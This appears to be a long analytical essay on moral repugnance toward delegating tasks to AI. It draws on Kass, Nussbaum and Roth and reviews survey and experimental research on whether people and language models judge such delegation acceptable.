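### Kass on the wisdom of repugnance

In early 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's cell. Opinion polls soon found overwhelming opposition to cloning people, though many opponents struggled to say what was wrong with it. The bioethicist Leon Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, argued that this did not discredit them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

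1. Some acts horrify almost everyone, such as father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder.
2. Nobody can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror. Someone who objects to incest only because of the genetic risks of inbreeding has missed most of what is wrong with it.
3. We don't distrust the horror for that reason.
4. In crucial cases, then, repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".
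5. Cloning is one of these cases, so the people who would permit it have to prove that the revulsion is mere timidity or superstition.

Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. He adds that this is "not always for the better", which implies that it sometimes is. He also tries to put part of the revulsion into words, in three claims that readers can assess whether or not they share it. He argues that cloning would confuse a child's identity, turn having children into a kind of manufacture, and give parents despotic control over who their child is.

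A more cautious version of this view has since reached the debate about AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, set up a Council on AI Ethics in February 2026. In the council's founding document, *Offloading Ourselves*, Brian Boyd credits Kass with the idea that gut feelings are worth taking seriously, but says they "may provoke more than they prove". In one of his examples, a churchgoer finds a sermon oddly forced, asks the pastor about it, and learns that AI wrote it because the week had been busy. Kass's standard would require the pastor to prove that nothing was wrong, whereas Boyd asks only that people stop and discuss why it bothers them.

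### Nussbaum on the people disgust has degraded

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, thinks Kass's examples do not support him. Rape and murder harm people who did not consent, a child cannot consent to incest with her father, and sex with animals usually hurts them. We can explain why these acts are wrong. Only mutilating or eating a corpse is harder to explain, and she thinks we should argue about that case instead of assuming that our revulsion is wise.

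She then lists groups of people who have also widely aroused disgust, including Jews, mixed-race couples, gay men, and people with disabilities who appear in public. If Kass says disgust was a good guide in all these cases, he is defending something monstrous. If he says it was sometimes a bad guide, he needs a way to tell good disgust from bad, and he cannot get one from a feeling that lies beyond argument.

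Kass relies on acts that nearly everyone still condemns, and Nussbaum on revulsions that most of her readers now consider shameful. Neither list is a fair sample, because each writer chose cases on which most readers already agree. Someone judging a new practice can't rely on such agreement. Nussbaum also points out that disgust misses some serious wrongs. Many societies have found racism and sexism normal, and some people admire greed.

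Revulsion could still be some evidence that a practice is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of new practices are seriously wrong, and that most people recoil from 80% of the wrong ones and 40% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 new practices, people would recoil from 16 that are wrong and 32 that are harmless. Learning that people recoil from a practice would therefore raise the chance that it is wrong from 20% to 33%, which justifies a closer look but not a ban. Nobody knows the true figures, but Nussbaum's history suggests that false alarms are not rare.

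Her explanation of why disgust misleads applies less well to machines. Drawing on the psychologist Paul Rozin's experiments, she argues that disgust is about contamination, and especially about reminders that we are animals who die and decay. Rozin's participants refused to eat a cockroach even after he had sterilised it. They usually liked a smell when he told them it came from cheese and loathed the same smell when he said it came from faeces. A machine judge does not remind people of decay. In the experiments on supportive messages, people similarly rated the same reply lower when they thought AI had written it. But a letter of sympathy is valuable partly because of who wrote it, so a reader who cares about that is not making the same mistake as someone who refuses a sterilised cockroach.

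According to BioEdge, the philosopher Jussi Niemela argues that revulsion at in vitro fertilisation and cloning shows only that they violate "folk biology", our instinctive ideas about living things. A talking machine might similarly violate our instinctive division of the world into minds and tools. That could explain why someone feels uneasy on meeting a robot priest, but it would not show that the unease is mistaken, because a feeling with an unreliable source can still be right.

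Even if objections to AI have nothing to do with contamination, anyone who relies on them still needs a way to tell good objections from bad ones. These objections could also degrade people. Someone who finds AI companions repellent may come to despise the lonely people who use them, and a guest who objects to machine-written wedding vows may be judging a groom who can't write his own because of a stroke.

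### Four ways repugnance can matter

Kass and Nussbaum disagree about whether revulsion is evidence of a wrong. Revulsion could also matter because it harms the people who feel it, constrains what is practical, or expresses a community's decision about its own practices. A company that wants to automate a task would get different advice in each case.

If repugnance is evidence, the company should find out what wrong it might point to and who would suffer it. Boyd does this with AI systems that select military targets. He traces a sense of unease about them to a specific problem. The human operator reportedly has too little time to check the machine's information, so it is unclear who answers for a mistake. A developer could fix that, or decide not to build the system. If nobody can identify a wrong after a serious search, the repugnance is weaker evidence.

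If repugnance counts as a harm, we have to ask who is upset and how badly. Nussbaum compares this to nuisance law, which penalises a person whose disgusting smells reach the neighbours. On this view, a company should keep its product away from people who would find it distressing. But people rarely notice AI in personal messages, so the easiest way to avoid distressing them is to hide its use. Distress alone therefore can't settle what a company should do. Counting the distress people feel merely from knowing what others do in private would also be dangerous, because a large enough majority could then forbid almost anything.

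Roth treats repugnance as a constraint that designers must work around, as he did with kidney exchange. On this view, a company should learn which features of its product provoke people and change them. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns objects on Crooked Timber that Roth leaves values out of his analysis. She argues that values can explain some of the cases that puzzle him, where people object to one practice but not to a similar one. Dwarf tossing, for instance, uses a person's physical vulnerability and reduces him to an object, whereas wife carrying doesn't. She also argues that Roth can't answer a question he considers important, which way of allocating a good is best, unless he says which values matter. She recommends Satz's theory of noxious markets to economists who want to include values in their analysis.

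Roth could reply that he is describing what people will accept, and that others can decide what they ought to accept. That is reasonable for an economist, but the company has to make the decision. Suppose the public would accept a sentencing system just as readily whether a judge read every file or merely signed every sentence. Roth's account gives no reason to prefer the first design, and the second is cheaper.

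The fourth possibility is that a community has authority over its own practices. Lord Devlin, a British judge, made a sweeping version of this claim in a 1959 lecture, responding to a government committee that had recommended legalising homosexual acts between consenting adults. He argued that a society may protect its moral code as it protects its government, and that the law may forbid conduct that the ordinary passenger on a London bus finds intolerable. Nussbaum agrees that a society needs a shared morality, but argues that its core political values, including personal liberty, can provide one.

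The narrower claim that a church can decide who preaches from its own pulpit, without proving to outsiders that it is right, is easier to defend. A company that sells sermon software should therefore find out who governs the practice in each church and accept their answer, even if the church next door gives a different one. *Say No To Reckless AI*, by the campaigners Stop the Race to Replace Humans, makes a similar demand for society as a whole, that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It doesn't specify which humans. Tim Worstall, a reader of Robeyns's post, raised the same problem about markets when he asked whose repugnance should prevail. He noted that majorities have often imposed bans that override civil liberties.

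| Repugnance as | What a developer needs to find out | Advice | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a wrong | What the wrong is and who suffers it | Pause, investigate, then fix or withdraw the product | A convincing explanation of why the reaction is mistaken |
| A harm to objectors | Who is upset, and how badly | Keep the product away from them | Fewer people being upset |
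| A constraint | Which features provoke people | Redesign the product | A version that people accept |
| A community's authority | Who governs the practice | Comply, or try to persuade them | A new decision by that community |

### Holding a principle whatever the benefits

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most people who oppose a use of AI say they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. In June, the psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) took the findings to a wider audience in an essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, which described how attitudes to AI have turned from preferences into moral positions. Michael Inzlicht, her doctoral supervisor and co-author on the paper, introduced the essay by complaining that people hold strong opinions about AI that they sometimes refuse to examine.

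Inzlicht thinks people should moralise as little as possible and, when they do, should let evidence change their minds. He worries that a principle that ignores consequences leaves no way to correct a mistaken majority, such as the majorities in many countries that have condemned homosexuality. Nussbaum has a similar worry about disgust.

According to the notes to the podcast *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*, Inzlicht also co-wrote "Against frictionless AI", a paper arguing that AI may take away the effort that makes thinking, writing and friendship worthwhile. That objection could grow stronger as AI improves, but it still depends on consequences, so evidence that people flourish without the effort would answer it.

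Oldemburgo de Mello, in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (August 2026), considers the reply that opposing AI on principle is perfectly reasonable. She accepts that it could be, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things.

There is a good case for holding some principles whatever the benefits of breaking them. Someone who opposes slavery does not ask how much it would add to national output, and a judge should refuse to convict an innocent man even if his conviction would prevent a riot. We would think less of either person if a large enough benefit changed their mind. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* adds a reason specific to machines. People who defend the value of humans by pointing to what humans do better must produce a new defence every time machines improve, a problem they would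 avoid by rejecting the comparison from the start.

Some defenders of taboos think that even discussing them does damage. *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, in The New Atlantis, describes how examining a taboo in public can itself seem corrupting. Fiske and Tetlock similarly found that merely making certain comparisons does harm. This may explain why some critics of AI refuse to say what would change their minds. But refusing to discuss taboos would protect bad ones just as well as good ones.

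Inzlicht's worry about homosexuality can be answered without making every principle give way to benefits. People could change their minds about gay relationships by asking who was being wronged and finding that nobody was, even if they saw no economic benefit. An opponent of slavery who is asked the same question can point to the people enslaved. Someone can therefore hold a principle regardless of benefits and still be open to argument about it. The survey tested only whether benefits would change opponents' views, so some of those it classed as consequence-insensitive might respond to a good argument of another kind.

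By this test, some objections to AI do much better than others. A person who objects to machine sentencing can say that it wrongs the defendant, because nobody has to answer his claim that the sentence is unjust. A person who objects to AI art, AI legal advice and AI companions all at once, as many respondents tended to, will find it hard to name one wrong common to all three. Tyler Austin Harper, in *Why Christian Intellectuals Are So Unsettled by AI*, argues that critics must start from the premise that humans have a universal nature that needs protection from technology. Even if he is right, the premise doesn't identify which uses threaten that nature. More practically, a June 2026 column in the Oman Observer urges people who fear what AI will do to culture to pick out particular uses that seem shameful and tell readers how not to use AI.

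### Who bears the cost

An onlooker who opposes a machine carer usually gives up nothing, because he wasn't going to use one. The person who would have used it may lose little if they can find and afford a human carer, but otherwise honouring the objection leaves them with no care at all. Wealthier people can usually pay for an alternative or travel to get one, as they do for surrogacy.

Objections to machines also protect jobs, which tend to be in better-paid occupations. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, alongside religious and family organisations. The unions have an obvious interest, though teachers may also know things about children that software companies don't. Some people are open about the economic motive. An article from the Prindle Institute compares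 choosing human-made goods to choosing union-made ones or fair-trade coffee, where the point is whom the money supports. Supporting workers is a legitimate reason to buy something, but a weaker reason to stop a person without a therapist from using a chatbot, because a government could support therapists' incomes in other ways.

Overriding an objection can also do harm. Once a cheap machine is in place, a health service may stop trying to recruit staff, and patients who want a human will have less chance of seeing one.

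### A region with no therapists

Suppose 1,500 people in a rural district have depression, and the nearest therapist is four hours away. A company offers the local clinic a chatbot. In year-long trials, the chatbot helped people with moderate depression as much as human therapists did, and it reliably referred anyone suicidal to an emergency service. Three million of the state's five million inhabitants find machine therapy repugnant.

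If their repugnance is evidence, the clinic should look for the wrong behind it. The chatbot may deceive lonely people by claiming to care about them, in which case the company can remove those claims. The state may well have abandoned the district by giving it a machine where richer places have people, but withholding the chatbot would not bring a therapist. The clinic could use it and continue to advertise for one. Kass might reply that therapy without a therapist violates something the trials could not detect, because they measured only benefits. But few people feel revulsion at a self-help book on depression, which also involves no therapist, so he would have to explain what makes the chatbot worse.

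If repugnance is a harm, most of the three million suffer very little of it, because they live elsewhere and will never see the chatbot. Their slight unease might still add up to more than the suffering of 1,500 depressed people, which seems a good reason not to count unease about what strangers do in private. A mother's distress at learning that her son confides in a machine is more direct. The clinic could explain the treatment to her if he agrees, but her distress is hardly a reason to leave him untreated.

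A designer who follows Roth would look for a version that people accept. The clinic might have a nurse meet each patient once and hire one therapist in a distant city to review the chatbot's conversations. Suppose this satisfies most objectors. A therapist working 35 hours a week would have 84 seconds a week for each of 1,500 patients, too little to read a conversation properly. The redesign would remove the repugnance without providing much supervision, the kind of result Robeyns's criticism of Roth should lead us to expect. Even this version would be illegal in Illinois, where the law forbids AI to communicate therapeutically with clients.

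If the question is one of authority, it matters which community decides. The state legislature has the legal power to ban the chatbot, and the company must obey. But most of the state's voters live near therapists, so the ban would burden other people. The district's residents have a better claim to decide what their own clinic offers. They might accept the chatbot for two years, or refuse it because they fear that if they accept it, the state will never send a therapist. Outsiders who think the refusal is a mistake could still have good reason to respect it. The residents would have a much weaker claim to stop a neighbour from using the chatbot at home.

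## Can an AI system tell which tasks people object to delegating?

An AI agent that finds a condolence message while clearing its user's inbox has to predict whether the user, the sender or anyone else would mind if it replied. It can't hold a public meeting or commission a survey first, as a clinic considering a therapy chatbot could. How accurately it can predict this depends partly on whether objections follow a regular pattern and partly on how much language models have already learned about what people consider appropriate.

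### Five qualities that predict acceptance

Eriksson and colleagues looked for a pattern by surveying 589 Americans, who matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. The survey covered 100 uses of AI. Half were by individuals, such as relying on AI for spiritual guidance, and half were by organisations, such as letting AI decide criminal sentences without human review. Each participant saw 12 items and ticked any of five descriptions that applied: the use is risky, it benefits someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, or it reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable each item was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The researchers had chosen the five descriptions from 12 candidates because these five best predicted acceptability in a pilot study.

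The share of people who ticked each description gives every item five scores between 0 and 1. Average acceptability ran from 1.31, for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. To test how well the five scores predict these averages, the researchers fitted an equation to 99 items, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every item. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability across items. With only risk and benefit in the equation, the figure fell to 69.6%. A developer who considers only risks and benefits would therefore miss a good part of what people object to.

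The researchers also fitted separate equations to three groups of items: 40 personal uses, 40 organisational uses and 20 ways of treating AI, such as insulting a voice assistant. The equation for personal uses is:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

One of the personal uses is having AI respond automatically to social invitations and messages. The equation works as follows for this item.

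| | Share who ticked it | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 3.90 |
| Risky | 0.21 | −1.04 | −0.22 |
| Benefits someone | 0.56 | +2.72 | +1.52 |
| Dishonest | 0.29 | −1.16 | −0.34 |
| Unnatural | 0.24 | −1.59 | −0.38 |
| Reduces accountability | 0.31 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Predicted acceptability | | | 4.45 |

Participants' average rating was 4.43, so the prediction is off by only 0.02. This overstates the equation's accuracy, because the item was one of the 40 that the researchers used to fit it. The equation is less accurate for some of the other items. For a robot that looks after an elderly parent, it predicts 3.28, but participants' average was 2.82.

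Reduced accountability carries about nine times as much weight when an organisation uses AI as when an individual does. Benefit carries less weight for organisational uses, and its effect there is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People seem to want someone to answer for what a court or an employer does, but they worry much less about accountability when a neighbour uses AI. A system that relied on these equations would therefore need to distinguish personal from organisational uses.

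Someone who hates the idea of robot carers may tick "risky" and "unnatural" just to express dislike, in which case the ticks don't explain the rating. To check for this, the researchers calculated each item's scores separately among people who found it acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two. This stopped an unpopular item from getting worse scores merely because more of its raters disliked it. The five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variance, slightly below the 50% threshold that the researchers had set for their main test. The two groups agreed fairly well about which items were risky, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They hardly agreed about which were beneficial, with a correlation of 0.20, which is a problem because benefit has the largest weight in the equation for personal uses.

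The model is still useful because it breaks a vague question into five more specific ones. It may be easier for an agent to estimate how many people would call an automatic reply dishonest than how acceptable they would find it overall. But people provided the scores in the study, and an agent facing a new task would have to produce its own scores.

### How well language models predict etiquette

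Language models are good at predicting what people consider appropriate in everyday situations. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023 they asked 555 Americans to rate, from 0 to 9, how appropriate the behaviour was in a selection of these situations. They later asked four language models to estimate the average American rating for every situation.

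GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was typically off by 0.68 points when it estimated the average rating for a situation. Its estimates were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Participants could give only whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates too, it still did better than 553 of them. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%. Newer models may do better still.

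The comparison favours the models in one respect, because the researchers asked them to predict the average rating but asked participants for their own. A participant who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counts as inaccurate, even if they know that other passengers object. Strimling and colleagues reply that such a rating is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard. This is plausible for singing on a bus, but less so for questions on which people hold strong and conflicting convictions, as many do about AI.

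The models also made some large mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43. The researchers suggest that the model treated reading as solitary and possibly disruptive, whereas participants thought of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, but GPT-5 rated it too high. All four models rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling there too low. When one model rated a situation too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. An agent that checks its judgement by consulting a different model may therefore get the same wrong answer.

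Mistakes like the one about church could easily happen with delegated tasks, because the same short description often fits very different acts. "Write a prayer" might mean a few lines for a service sheet or a prayer for a dying friend.

### The same act from a person and from a machine

A model that predicts manners accurately could still misjudge how people will react when a machine does the task. People have written about manners for centuries, but about agents that answer invitations for only a few years. More importantly, a person performs the behaviour in all 555 situations, whereas an objection to delegation is about a machine performing it.

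Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found a gap of this kind. Participants rated how appropriate an action was and earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one. The bonus gave them a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate, which is closer to a social norm than their private opinion is.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom judged different ways for one player to divide £10 with another, who had to accept the split. One group read that the first player had chosen the split, and the other that the player had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, but the second group rated eight of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate than the first group did. These included the equal split, which scored about 0.2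 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. A system that had learned only how people judge human decisions would therefore choose the most appropriate split but overestimate how appropriate people would find it.

In the second experiment, the other player could reject the offer, which left both with nothing. The 1,505 American participants rated how appropriate it was to reject various offers. They thought it no less appropriate for a language model to reject a person's offer than for another person to do so. So people minded a language model dividing the money, but not rejecting someone else's division. Participants also thought it more appropriate to reject a language model's offer than the same offer from a person, but only if the offer was generous. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a machine giving away too much money belonging to the person it acts for.

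The experiments used small sums in artificial games, and the participants came from two similar countries, but they show that what people expect of a machine can depend on its role and on whom it represents. A system could not have worked out these differences just from knowing how people should play.

There seems to be no published test of whether language models can predict which tasks people object to delegating. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two models rated 18,796 work tasks on how far AI agents could do them. By these ratings, agents could do at least a substantial part of the work in half the tasks, but could complete only 2.4% of the tasks without a human step. The ratings can't substitute for predictions of objections, because a model could correctly rate an agent as able to write a eulogy and still be unable to predict whether the family would mind.

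*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults, who considered a selection of 45 possible uses of AI agents. Those who expected automation to reduce their personal fulfilment were less keen on it, and many wanted the agent to do most of the work while a person kept the final say. These answers would be useful for testing a model's predictions, but the survey covers only people's preferences.

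A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could describe new uses of AI, since a model may have read published ratings of the old ones, and have people rate them using Niszczota and Antoniou's method. They could then ask language models, like the human raters, to predict the most common answer. Giving both the same task would remove the models' advantage in the study of 555 situations.

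### What an average hides

Suppose four people rate one use of AI 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another 1, 1, 7 and 7. Both uses average 4, the middle of the scale. Nobody has strong feelings about the first, but half the group finds the second completely unacceptable. An agent that had only the averages would treat the two uses alike.

Three of the uses that Eriksson and colleagues studied average exactly 4: AI that makes financial decisions such as buying and selling stocks, AI that tracks everything its user does, and AI that predicts crimes before they happen. The averages don't show whether people were indifferent to these uses or deeply divided. Division is possible. American Protestant churchgoers, for example, are almost evenly split over pastors using AI to help prepare sermons.

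Averages are an even poorer guide to individuals. Only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between uses. The rest came from differences between people rating the same use and from random variation in their answers, so an agent that knew the exact average for every use still couldn't account for most of the variation. This is compatible with the 91.4% because each average combines the answers of about 70 people, which cancels out most individual differences. Predictions about the average can help a company launching a product for millions of customers, but an agent writing to one widow needs to know what she would think, and her view may be very different from the average American's.

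Much of the research on moral judgement in language models has a related weakness. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 studies and found that 52 scored models against a reference answer, such as the judgement of a crowd or an expert. Only ten considered whether an answer was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. When reasonable people disagree, a model can get full marks by giving the majority's answer without identifying the minority's view.

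A system would be more useful if it predicted how many people would object, how strongly, and who they would be. Google could not tell from the good average score for "Dear Sydney" that it would draw an angry reaction.

### Different places, old text and changing answers

Only Americans rated the 100 uses of AI and the 555 situations. Strimling and colleagues warn that language models may do worse at predicting norms in societies very different from the United States. Dong and colleagues' survey of 20 countries suggests that such differences matter for delegation too, since fear of AI judges and doctors was much higher in some countries than in others. A system used worldwide has to adjust its predictions to each place, or even to each congregation. Yet only 13 of the 69 studies reviewed by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a model can adapt its moral judgements to a different outlook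 when asked.

A language model also learns mostly from text written before a certain date. This did little harm in the study of everyday manners, because views about crying on a bus probably changed little between the survey in 2023 and the tests in 2025. Opinions about AI may change faster, especially since people who have experienced a particular use tend to find it more acceptable. If a model learned mainly from articles written in 2024, its training data would include much about chatbots that draft fan letters but little about agents that send them.

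The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Strimling and colleagues therefore asked each question five times and averaged the answers, but an agent may rely on a single answer during a task. Among the studies that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, only 28 checked whether models gave consistent judgements when researchers repeated a question or presented a similar case. For the others, we can't tell whether a slight change of wording would have produced a different judgement.

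### Noticing that there is a question

Even accurate and stable answers are useful only if the system identifies the right question to answer. Snoswell and colleagues point out that almost all the studies gave models scenarios in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one study required models to find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model can recognise that it needs more information before it judges.

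Suppose a man asks his AI agent to deal with 60 unread messages. Most are newsletters, receipts and meeting requests. One is from a cousin, who says that his uncle died on Tuesday and that she hopes he can come to the funeral on Friday. The agent sees that he has a meeting on Friday and politely declines the invitation on his behalf.

The agent treated the funeral invitation like any other, though it would very likely have said no if anyone had asked whether a machine should decline one without consulting its user. The 4.43 for automatic replies to "social invitations and messages" would not have helped, because that category covers barbecues as well as funerals. A realistic test would hide a few messages like the cousin's among hundreds of ordinary ones and count how many of those few the agent sets aside for its user.

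### Would a better machine change the answer?

An agent that notices a possible objection can sometimes ask the person about it. Suppose a woman tells her agent not to write to her brother. The agent could ask whether she would still object if it wrote better letters. Her objection is about performance if she says its last letter was stiff and got her nephew's name wrong, but it is one of principle if she says she ought to write to her own brother. Friis and Riley applied the same test to whole occupations in their survey.

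Her reason for objecting affects how long the agent can rely on what it has learned. If she objected to stiff prose, her objection may disappear with the next version of the software, and an agent that had recorded a permanent ban would be wrong about what she wants. If she objected on principle, an agent that had recorded a complaint about style would wrongly treat each improvement in its writing as addressing her objection.

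A question about whether someone would accept a better machine should name the improvement, because "better" can mean several things. A better letter of apology might have fewer clichés, or it might come from someone who is sorrier. A person who says she would accept a better machine may be imagining one that feels remorse, which the next version will not do. It is safer to ask, for instance, whether she would mind if the letters had no mistakes and sounded like her. She may still not believe that a machine could make no mistakes, or may be wrong about how she would feel. Her answer is also not evidence of how her brother would feel, and he might be hurt by a letter that she was happy to delegate.

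The five-quality equation is a poor substitute for asking people. Participants gave a robot that looks after children an average rating of 1.89, and the equation predicts 1.99. If everyone came to see the robot as beneficial and not risky, but still found it just as unnatural, dishonest and damaging to accountability, the equation would predict 5.20, almost the same as the rating for AI that improves the style of personal messages.

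No use in the survey came close to that combination of scores for risk and benefit, so the prediction is not reliable. But it shows that, because the equation adds the qualities together, a large enough benefit can make up for a good deal of unnaturalness. People whose objections are consequence-insensitive do not accept benefits as compensation, and childcare workers come second on Friis and Riley's repugnance scale. A system can therefore treat a low prediction as a sign that people object, but it can't tell from the prediction whether a better machine would satisfy them.

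### Watching how people react

An agent can also learn from how people respond to what others do. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, explain norms in terms of sanctions, by which they mean any words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. A sanction can be as mild as a reminder or as severe as losing a job. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their account of how a norm arises runs roughly as follows:

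1. People tend to repeat what they have seen others do, simply because there is a precedent for it.
2. They also do less of what meets with disapproval and more of what meets with approval, even when the reaction was aimed at somebody else.
3. Approving and disapproving are themselves habits that people copy from one another.
4. When people across a society, including strangers, regularly condemn the same act in the same situation because others do, there is a norm against it.

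According to this theory, a norm is a pattern in people's reactions. It may be unwritten and have no good reason behind it. For example, people generally agree when someone is standing too close in a conversation, but they can't state the correct distance. No list of rules could cover every norm of this kind, so a system has to learn many of them from cases.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system should watch how people sanction one another as well as how they respond to the system itself. For example, it could study which forum posts led moderators to ban someone. Leibo and colleagues think a special button for disapproval would miss too much, because some communities show disapproval through sarcastic remarks instead. A system also needs information about the setting, since a joke that suits a comedy club may not suit a kindergarten. Chatbots often lack this information, and may not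 be able to tell whether they are talking to one person or a crowd. The system must also learn how widely a rule applies. A family may have its own rule that birthday cards are always handwritten, and an agent could learn it only from that family.

Vanderbilt's email about the Michigan shooting drew criticism from students and led to the deans' temporary departure. Another university's AI system could learn from news reports of this reaction without sending such an email itself. But this single episode would not be enough to tell whether the students object to AI in any official message or only in one about people's deaths.

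Sanctions can also mislead a system. In 2016 a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive remarks. Leibo and colleagues recommend that a system assess whether the people it learns from are trustworthy, and that developers test a newly learned norm before the system acts on it. They also note that people on social media often condemn someone to show which group they belong to, and that many such posts can give the false impression that everyone agrees. A system that measured objections by counting angry posts would probably overestimate them.

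With personal messages, an AI system is likely to make the opposite error and underestimate how many people object, because most recipients don't realise when AI has written a message to them. An agent that receives grateful replies to a hundred condolence letters might conclude that the recipients don't mind machine-written condolences, when none of them knew a machine had written the letters. Only reactions from people who knew a machine wrote the message are evidence of whether they accept its use.

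For many new uses of AI, there may not yet be a norm to detect. If about half of churchgoers approve of a pastor preparing sermons with AI and the other half disapprove, their reactions do not form the consistent pattern that the theory requires. Any single verdict from an AI system would then be wrong. The system would be more accurate if it reported that churchgoers disagree and found out what this pastor's congregation thinks.

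## Are the limits on machine work moving, and do AI systems move them?

An AI system's accurate report of how churchgoers feel about AI-assisted sermons in 2026 could be out of date by 2030. People may get used to such sermons, or like them less after hearing a few. The system can also influence these attitudes, because each sermon it helps write gives a congregation some experience of them.

### Experience and acceptance

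In their survey of 100 uses of AI, Eriksson and colleagues also measured participants' experience with each use. For nearly every use, people with more experience found it more acceptable. The median correlation was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational uses. Squaring these figures shows that experience accounts for about 12% of the differences in opinion about a typical personal use and about 4% about a typical organisational use.

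The pattern is stronger across uses than across people. Participants tended to be most accepting of the uses they had most experience with, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.73. One exception was letting AI make hiring decisions without human review, which had a higher experience score than most uses (2.31 out of 5) but an average acceptability of only 2.73 out of 7.

Eriksson and colleagues say these results are consistent with a feedback loop, in which acceptable uses spread and the resulting experience makes them more acceptable. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the survey can't show whether experience or acceptance came first. People who already approve of a use are more likely to try it. This self-selection should matter less for organisational uses, since job applicants don't choose whether a company screens them with AI, and the correlation is indeed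 lower there. General enthusiasm for AI could also lead people both to use it more and to accept more uses. For personal uses, one of the statements that measured experience was "I personally do this", so a person who had tried an AI companion, hated it and stopped would probably disagree and be counted as having little experience.

To find out whether using AI causes acceptance, researchers would have to randomly assign who uses it, then compare the groups' opinions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that such an experiment is practical in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the others and spent more time with people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use.

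That experiment dealt with loneliness and social life, but researchers could run a similar one and ask participants before and after whether a machine should write an apology. Taking AI away from regular users would not show how newcomers react, so researchers would also need to give it to people who have never used it. Neither version would reveal much about onlookers, whose opinions may depend on what their neighbours do. To study them, researchers could introduce a therapy chatbot in randomly chosen towns and survey everyone in those towns and in the others.

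### Robot preachers

Using a machine in a practice can also weaken that practice. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) begins with a study at Kodaiji, the Kyoto temple with the android preacher Mindar. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, gave each of them 1,000 yen (about $8), and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. They found that 68% of those who had heard Mindar gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human.

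Visitors were not randomly assigned to a preacher, and those who heard Mindar were much less likely to believe in a god. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations, but the two preachers also gave different sermons.

A second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, avoided both problems. A robot gave the sermon on randomly chosen days, and a human gave the same sermon on the other days. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot donated about 27% less on average. They were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple or pass on the sermon's message, though these differences were smaller. The study lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the results.

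In a third study, 274 participants recruited online as Christians read the same sermon, attributed to either a preacher or an AI program. They rated how committed they would feel if they heard it at their place of worship. The average rating was 6.41 out of 10 when the sermon was attributed to a preacher and 5.41 when it was attributed to an AI.

Jackson and colleagues attribute these results to credibility. People are more likely to adopt a belief from someone who has made sacrifices for it, such as a celibate priest, because a person who didn't believe would be unlikely to make them. A robot has nothing to sacrifice. In Singapore, visitors rated both the preacher and the temple as less credible when the temple used the robot.

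These studies did not test whether hearing a robot makes people more opposed to robot preachers. A visitor could leave thinking that the robot was harmless but that the temple was less worth supporting. A survey only about whether robot preachers are acceptable would miss that loss of support. The visitors heard one sermon and answered questions straight afterwards, so the studies can't show the effects of years of robot preaching. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) make the much larger claim that automation helps to explain why religion has declined around the world. That is harder to establish because societies that automate early also tend to differ from others in wealth and education.

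There is weaker evidence that opposition to AI has hardened as more people use it. Moral language surged in American headlines after ChatGPT's launch, but this doesn't show that experience turned anybody against AI, because the people who wrote the headlines may not have been the ones who had started using AI.

### Telling a machine one's troubles

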